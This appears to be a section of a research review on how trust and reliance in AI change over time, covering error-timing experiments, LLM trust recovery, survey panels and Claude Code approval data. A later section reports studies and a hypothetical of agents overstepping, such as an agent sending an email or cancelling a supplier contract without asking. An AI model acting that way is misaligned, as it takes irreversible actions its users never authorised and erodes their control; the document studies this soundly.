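In the legal experiment, late errors lowered trust without significantly lowering reliance. A driving study found a wider gap between trust and reliance. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a simulated self-driving car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half the students began each session with ten videos in which the car handled the hazard, and half with ten in which it failed. All the students then watched twenty more videos in which the car was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate, failing one, four or six times. Each student completed three sessions, one at each accuracy level.

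Each video paused before the car reacted, and the student said whether they would take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. Ayoub and colleagues calculated two measures from these answers:

- the agreement fraction, the share of videos in which the first answer matched the outcome (leaving the car in charge when it coped, or taking over when it failed)
- the switch fraction, the share in which the student changed their answer

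Stated trust recovered almost at once. Among students about to see the 70% car, it averaged 1.6 out of 7 after ten failures and 3.3 one video later. Over the twenty videos, it depended strongly on the car's accuracy but not significantly on the opening run (p = 0.34). The behavioural measures, by contrast, depended on the opening run but not significantly on accuracy. Students who began with successes had a higher agreement fraction at all three accuracy levels, though the difference at 80% was only marginal (p = 0.087). Students who began with failures switched more often. The paper's abstract reports that they switched less, but its results and discussion both report more switching.

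An early failure affected students' later actions but not their average trust ratings, though the ratings may have missed a lasting loss of trust in the car. The questions asked about "this situation", so students could rate only the video they had just watched. Ratings dropped sharply for a single failure and rose again on the next successful video, which fits this explanation. The item closest to ordinary trust, "I trust the automation in this situation", did differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.045), even though the six-item average did not.

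The agreement fraction is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a higher value could mean more reliance on the car or better guesses about when it would fail. A student who never took over would have agreed with the car in 95%, 80% and 70% of the videos at the three accuracy levels, so agreement should have fallen with accuracy. It hardly changed, perhaps because students could see some failures coming. Every failure happened in bad weather, and only three of the successful videos showed bad weather.

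This is also not a clean test of order, because the two groups saw different numbers of errors. At the 70% level, students who began with successes saw the car succeed in 24 of 30 videos, while the others saw it succeed in 14. The second group would therefore be less willing to rely on the car even if students only counted failures and ignored their order. Without a third group that saw its ten failures at the end, we can't tell whether the opening failures mattered because they came first or because they added ten to the total.

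A small student experiment, presented through the Berlin University Alliance in 2025, did vary the timing of errors and also found a gap between trust and behaviour. Participants rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, as would be expected if people give recent events more weight. But the timing made no significant difference to how far they moved towards the AI's advice. The students who ran the experiment wondered whether most participants had noticed the errors at all, but if they hadn't, the difference in ratings would be hard to explain.

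Gao and Lee's threshold could explain why trust can change without a change in reliance. A small drop in trust after a late error may not be enough to make people take over, and people who took over after an early error may keep control even as their trust recovers.

### Recovery with language models

Recent studies of language models have measured recovery more closely than they have tested the timing of errors. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, people rated the answer's reliability and their overall trust in the model.

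Trust dropped immediately and then recovered much more slowly than the reliability ratings, as one would expect if people judge each answer separately but carry their opinion of the model from one question to the next. This also helps explain the driving study, whose trust questions were closer to Martell and colleagues' question about the single answer. Researchers will see faster recovery when they ask about the latest output than when they ask about the system, even from the same person on the same day.

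The recovery followed a logarithmic curve, quick at first and then slower. Recovery slows under both the linear rule and the tally, so the general shape fits both. Each participant also received one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three, so the later correct answers may have mattered more than any of the remedies. Martell and colleagues suggest that early errors may damage trust permanently. They found slow recovery after an early error, but they had no group that saw the error late, and they measured ratings rather than decisions.

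*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis from Vienna, has the same limitation. It tested 18 people who wore an augmented-reality display and used language-model guidance that contained errors. Trust fell after early errors and then levelled off. People who trusted the guidance more spent less effort verifying it, as measured by eye-tracking, and followed it more often when it was wrong. Reduced checking could make late errors look harmless in other experiments, because a person who has seen a long run of good advice may have stopped checking by the time the first mistake arrives. It can't be the whole explanation for the legal experiment, where trust fell after late errors, so people must have noticed at least some of them.

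### How bad the error looks

Of these designs, the one in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) most closely matches the manager and her colleague. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social-media moderators and showed them 14 images with an AI's verdict on each. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one. The false alarms varied in severity. People rated their trust once, at the end, so there were no ratings from different stages to average.

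Both timing and severity affected trust, and the order of the outputs mattered more in the low-stakes setting. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging outputs to end on a good one. This would work only if recent events count for more, which suggests something like the linear rule rather than a lasting first impression. But people who saw the error last rated their trust immediately afterwards. A rating the next day would show whether the error had changed their opinion of the AI or only their mood. Each of the sixteen combinations of timing, severity and setting also had only about 23 people.

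The severity of an error could reverse the effect of its timing. Freel and colleagues cite one robot experiment in which a failure at the end lowered trust more than an earlier one, and another in which severe errors at the start did more harm than severe ones at the end. In the insect study, one participant could not forgive how absurd the early mistakes were. A first impression might therefore last if the first error is shocking but fade if it is routine.

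People may rely on an AI about as much after it makes errors on easy tasks as after it makes them on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested 577 people with a generative AI that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and measured how much they would pay to use it. People who saw errors on easy tasks bid an average of $0.23, and people who saw them on hard tasks bid $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. A task's difficulty doesn't determine how much harm an error does, however. Getting a simple sum wrong may do none, while a wrong answer to a hard medical question may do a great deal.

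These results therefore do not establish a single rule. The best evidence for a lasting first impression comes from trained people who had to spot errors themselves, and from users who relied less on an algorithm they could not adjust because it made a substantial early error. Evidence that recent events count for more comes mostly from ratings of trust, some of them taken immediately after the error. Reliance recovered in the legal and housing experiments, where people could check the advice or combine it with their own judgment, and the tally explains those results about as well as any other rule. The experiments differed in task, feedback, user control and error severity, so any of these could explain a difference between their results.

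## Workplace records and long-running panels

Most of the experiments described so far took a single sitting, and the longest lasted about two weeks. Workplace records and repeated surveys cover months of ordinary use, so they can show whether people who start to delegate more continue to do so. But over those months the AI improves, the work changes and some people stop using the system. Any of these can raise or lower measured delegation even if no one's trust changes.

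### Store managers who grew apart

A study in *MIS Quarterly* followed 875 store managers who could delegate tasks to an AI system. The researchers found a potential polarisation. Managers who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its involvement.

Nobody can observe willingness directly, so the researchers used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each person is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as low or high willingness. Each state has its own typical behaviour, and in each period the person has some chance of moving to another state. Akash and colleagues modelled trust in a robot in a similar way, with hidden low and high states.

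Suppose that the bread manager lets the software place each order with a probability of 0.2 when her willingness is low and 0.8 when it is high. One week she delegates four orders out of five, which is 64 times as likely in the high state as in the low one. If she was certainly in the low state the week before, and the chance of moving up is 5% a week, the model gives a probability of about 77% that she has moved. If she had delegated only three orders, the probability would be about 17%. Under the model, one slightly unusual week is therefore probably chance, while behaviour that is very unusual or stays unusual probably reflects a change of state.

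Polarisation can arise when people differ in their chances of moving. In the invented example below, the manager thinks well of the software and her colleague at another branch does not.

| | Manager | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of moving from low to high | 10% | 2% |
| Weekly chance of moving from high to low | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of being in the high state after ten weeks, starting low | 60% | 12% |
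| Share of weeks in the high state, in the long run | 83% | 17% |
| Average delegation level, in the long run | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The two diverge although they started in the same state, but neither reaches 0 or 1. Polarisation among real managers would therefore not confirm the prediction of some models that delegation ends up at one of those extremes.

The researchers attribute the changes to a feedback loop. Managers keep appraising the AI's performance, their appraisals change how willing they are to delegate, and that willingness affects how they assess the AI's capability. The study draws on instance-based learning theory, in which people choose by recalling how similar choices turned out. Willingness to delegate may affect managers' assessments because those who delegate more have more of the AI's results to recall. A single appraisal that turns good or bad could drive such a loop, without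 separate forces of trust and distrust.

A model with a few states can also make people look more divided than they are. If most managers' willingness lay near the middle of a continuous scale, a two-state model would still sort them into low and high. Similarly, if some managers always delegate and others never do, a model that ignores these lasting differences will make the states look hard to leave. Researchers could check by testing whether the model or one in which willingness varies continuously better predicts data from weeks not used to fit either model.

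Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to outperform the others. Delegation may have improved their results, or better managers may be quicker to recognise a useful tool. The AI may also work better in stores with steady demand, in which case the managers who took tasks back would have been right to do so. Pressure from head office could also raise delegation in some stores, whatever their managers thought. Comparing stores can't separate these explanations unless the order in which they get the system is unrelated to their managers, as it could be in a staggered introduction.

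### Ten months of asking the same people

WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a study that surveyed over 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks and disclose information to AI, particularly for personally meaningful activities. Delegation of professional writing stayed relatively stable. The summary doesn't name the researchers or give the size of the decline.

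The design matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, describes six waves of that panel, two months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025. The first wave had 1,007 participants, according to Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen?*. They report that people indicated how much AI help they would prefer with eight writing tasks, on the four-step scale from Lubars and Tan. The panel's codebook, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Database API Reference* (2025), lists the tasks:

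- a work email, a formal letter, a job application and a summary of a business meeting
- a condolence card, a social media post, a personal letter and a birthday invitation

These answers are stated preferences, so they can fall without p falling. Someone might say in July that she would write a condolence card herself, then ask a chatbot for help when a neighbour dies in August.

The tasks in workplace records may change over time, and asking about writing in all six waves avoids that problem. Improvements in the models are also unlikely to have caused the decline, because better AI writing should make people want more of it, unless they object to AI help with a personal letter however good it is.

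Dropout is harder to rule out as a cause of a falling average. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 434 participants in the sixth wave, or 43% of the original group. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien addressed its invitation to that wave, in the *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, to people who had taken part in all five earlier ones. If those who stayed had an average preference of 2.4 on the four-point scale throughout, and those who left had an average of 2.6, the overall average would fall from 2.51 to 2.40 although nobody had changed their mind. Dropout could also hide part of a real decline if people who lose interest in AI also lose interest in surveys about it. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing each person only with their own earlier answers, but the result still describes only the people who stayed.

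The sample may also have been unusually keen on AI at the start, since Henestrosa notes that the panel consisted mainly of AI users. Some people recruited because they use a new technology will be only briefly enthusiastic about it, and their answers would become less positive later even if the AI never disappointed them. Henestrosa also warns of inattention and fatigue, especially in the first and last waves, which had more questions.

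None of this easily explains why personal tasks fell more than professional ones. Dropout would produce that difference only if the people who left had been unusually keen on using AI for birthday invitations but not for work emails. Tired participants would presumably answer both kinds of question carelessly. Novelty is a better candidate, because asking a chatbot for a comic invitation is fun the first few times, whereas asking it to summarise a meeting rarely is. Employers could also have kept the professional figures up by encouraging staff to use AI.

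People may also want to do some personal tasks themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about AI agents in everyday situations, giving each person nine of 45. Those who worried that automation would reduce their personal fulfilment wanted less automation, even after the researchers accounted for trust and several other factors. A person can therefore trust an AI to write a good letter and still refuse to delegate it. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether this worry grew. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional tasks and matters of physical or mental health, so the results don't divide simply between work and private life.

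In its summary, WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned where AI was useful and adjusted. That is possible, but falling willingness alone doesn't show it. Researchers would also need evidence that people withdrew mainly from tasks that AI did worse than they did. It isn't obvious what "worse" would mean for a task like writing a condolence card.

Trust does seem to predict who delegates. Luther and Kimmerle found that, in the first wave, people who perceived AI as more trustworthy or more humanlike were more willing to delegate writing to it, while seeing it as intelligent or as a social actor made no such difference. WRKdefined reports that trust kept predicting delegation over the ten months. These findings could reflect stable differences between trusting and sceptical people, so they don't show that lost trust caused the decline.

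Ehrhardt set out to test more directly whether a change in a person's trust predicts their willingness to delegate two months later, and whether losses of trust have a larger effect than gains. His abstract describes the tests but does not give results. A larger effect of losses would be evidence for asymmetric updating outside the laboratory.

Comparing new and experienced users at a single point in time can suggest the opposite trend. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and commerce, reports that people new to generative AI used it for an average of 6.6 personal tasks, compared with 11 for those with at least a year's experience. The groups differed much less in the share who said AI had fully or mostly replaced their previous way of doing things, at 33% of new users and 38% of experienced ones. The experienced group includes only people who found AI useful enough to keep using it,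 so the comparison can show growth even if no individual's use grew. Someone can also use AI for more kinds of task while handing over a smaller share of each.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The user can approve each action before it happens or let the agent approve its own actions. Each turn begins with an instruction from the user, who can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of these choices to study how supervision changes with experience.

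New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. If automatic approval shows trust and interruption shows distrust, both were higher among experienced users.

The two figures are better explained by a change in how people supervise agents. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her main way to correct it. Anthropic similarly explains, in the findings reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, that experienced users tend to stop reviewing every action and instead step in when needed.

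How much of the rise in interruptions could come from this switch alone? Suppose that all sessions have the same number of turns, and that users never change how often they interrupt within each kind of session. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9% while automatic sessions go from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

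0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, and experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same kind of session. They may notice mistakes sooner, or give the agent harder tasks, where it needs more correction.

The records also include two measures of delegation that move in opposite directions as users gain experience. The share of sessions with fully automatic approval doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, while the share of turns that the agent finishes without interruption falls from 0.95 to 0.91. A researcher could therefore conclude that experience raises delegation or lowers it, depending on which measure they had.

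Manual approval may involve less supervision than it appears to. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that approving can become a habit. If a user who approves 97 of every 100 requests switches to automatic approval, and the agent's requests stay the same, she changes the outcome of only three. Yet a record of her settings would show delegation going from 0 to 1. But the 97% doesn't prove that users approve without looking, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve.

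Default settings can also change how much people delegate. When Anthropic collected the figures on experience, users had to approve every action unless they changed a setting. The company acknowledges, in the text reprinted by The Greek Courier, that part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. A user who trusted the agent from the first day but took a month to find the setting would appear to have grown more trusting. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which reduces the need for manual approval, the default on several plans, so users on those plans who never change the setting will now appear to delegate more than before.

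Selection could also explain the original rise. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the report in February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had started about five a day since joining, and such people may have worked differently from the beginning. Suppose that a fifth of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, automatic approval would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behavior. Comparing the heaviest users' later sessions with their own first fifty would test this.

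The agent also improved during these months. Anthropic reports that the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January. The growth was smooth across model releases, which the company takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. This is only weak evidence that trust built up gradually. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists more ambitious tasks and continuous product improvements as other likely causes, and both would also produce smooth growth. The longest turns are also not typical, since the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, an online wiki.

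The usage figures show that supervision changed with experience, but not how much of the change came from trust. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in autonomous use. It reports, for example, that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more bundles of code changes, but the teams that chose it may already have been more productive.

### When the agent does something nobody asked for

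The models discussed earlier mostly count an outcome as a success or a failure based on whether the AI did the task well. But an agent that acts by itself can do the task well and still overstep. Suppose the bread manager's software orders the right number of loaves but also cancels her contract with the flour supplier, without asking, because it has found a cheaper supplier. She might take decisions back from it even if the new flour is just as good.

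In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this reaction "delegation regret". They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. The agent had to find a payment deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, students rated seven things from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and whether they wanted it to ask before acting.

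Trust fell most sharply for the email, where it averaged 3.10. Students also wanted the agent to ask first more than they did for any other task, with an average of 4.65. The assignment check had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Students expressed regret when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result as successful. They would often tolerate imperfect work, but not an unauthorised action that other people would see and that they couldn't undo.

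Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to others, rather than stakes alone, appeared to lower trust. With only one email task, they can't separate those two features from the task's other features. They classify both the email and the assignment check as irreversible, but in the assignment check the agent only identified the file and checked for missing materials, and the student could still correct any mistake before submitting. The important difference may therefore be whether the agent acts or only advises. An experiment could test this directly by having the agent either send an email or leave the same text as a draft.

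The study measured the students' trust and wish for control, but not whether they later chose to use the agent again. The students were new to such agents, so some of their alarm could have been surprise that would fade with practice. They also worked with invented documents and a test email account, which may have made them less worried than they would have been if a real professor had been involved.

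If the reaction carries over to real use, it will probably change which steps people delegate before it changes how many tasks they delegate. A student who regrets the email could still let the agent write every message but press "send" herself. The number of tasks she gives the agent would stay the same, but the number of actions it takes without her approval would fall.

Experienced Claude Code users moved the other way, towards fewer approvals, but the two results are compatible. Programmers can often inspect and reverse a change to their code, and they may have seen the agent work hundreds of times. The students were judging an agent that was new to them, and one of its actions was sending an email, which they could not undo.

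### What to record and what to randomise

Records of behaviour show things a short experiment can't. In the coding data, people chose their own tasks, benefited from the work and could stop using the agent at any time. The data also show forms of supervision that experimenters might not think to offer, such as letting the AI run and then interrupting it, which participants can't do if they can only accept or reject an answer.

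Experiments are better than workplace records at showing why behaviour changes. Researchers can keep the AI the same, choose when it fails, decide at random who sees the failures, and ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Asking for that first answer matters more over a long period, because people can learn from the AI. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* reports six studies of corporate credit rating, each with three sessions, using an AI that outperformed its users. As people gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. A company's records of final ratings would show growing agreement with the AI. Part of that agreement would come from analysts who had changed their own judgment before they saw the advice, though a manager might conclude that staff were deferring to the AI more.

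Laboratory work can also establish whether people know how well the AI is doing, which workplace records rarely include. This omission matters because students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues responded to an adviser's track record only when they learned the right answers. A store manager who keeps delegating may have seen a year of good results, or may be unable to tell good results from bad.

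A company could combine the two methods by randomly assigning new users to start with manual or automatic approval and letting everyone change the setting. If the groups still differed after 200 sessions, defaults and habit would explain much of what looks like trust. If they converged, people would probably be choosing their own level of supervision. To avoid selection bias, the company would have to count everyone it had assigned, including people who quit after a few sessions.
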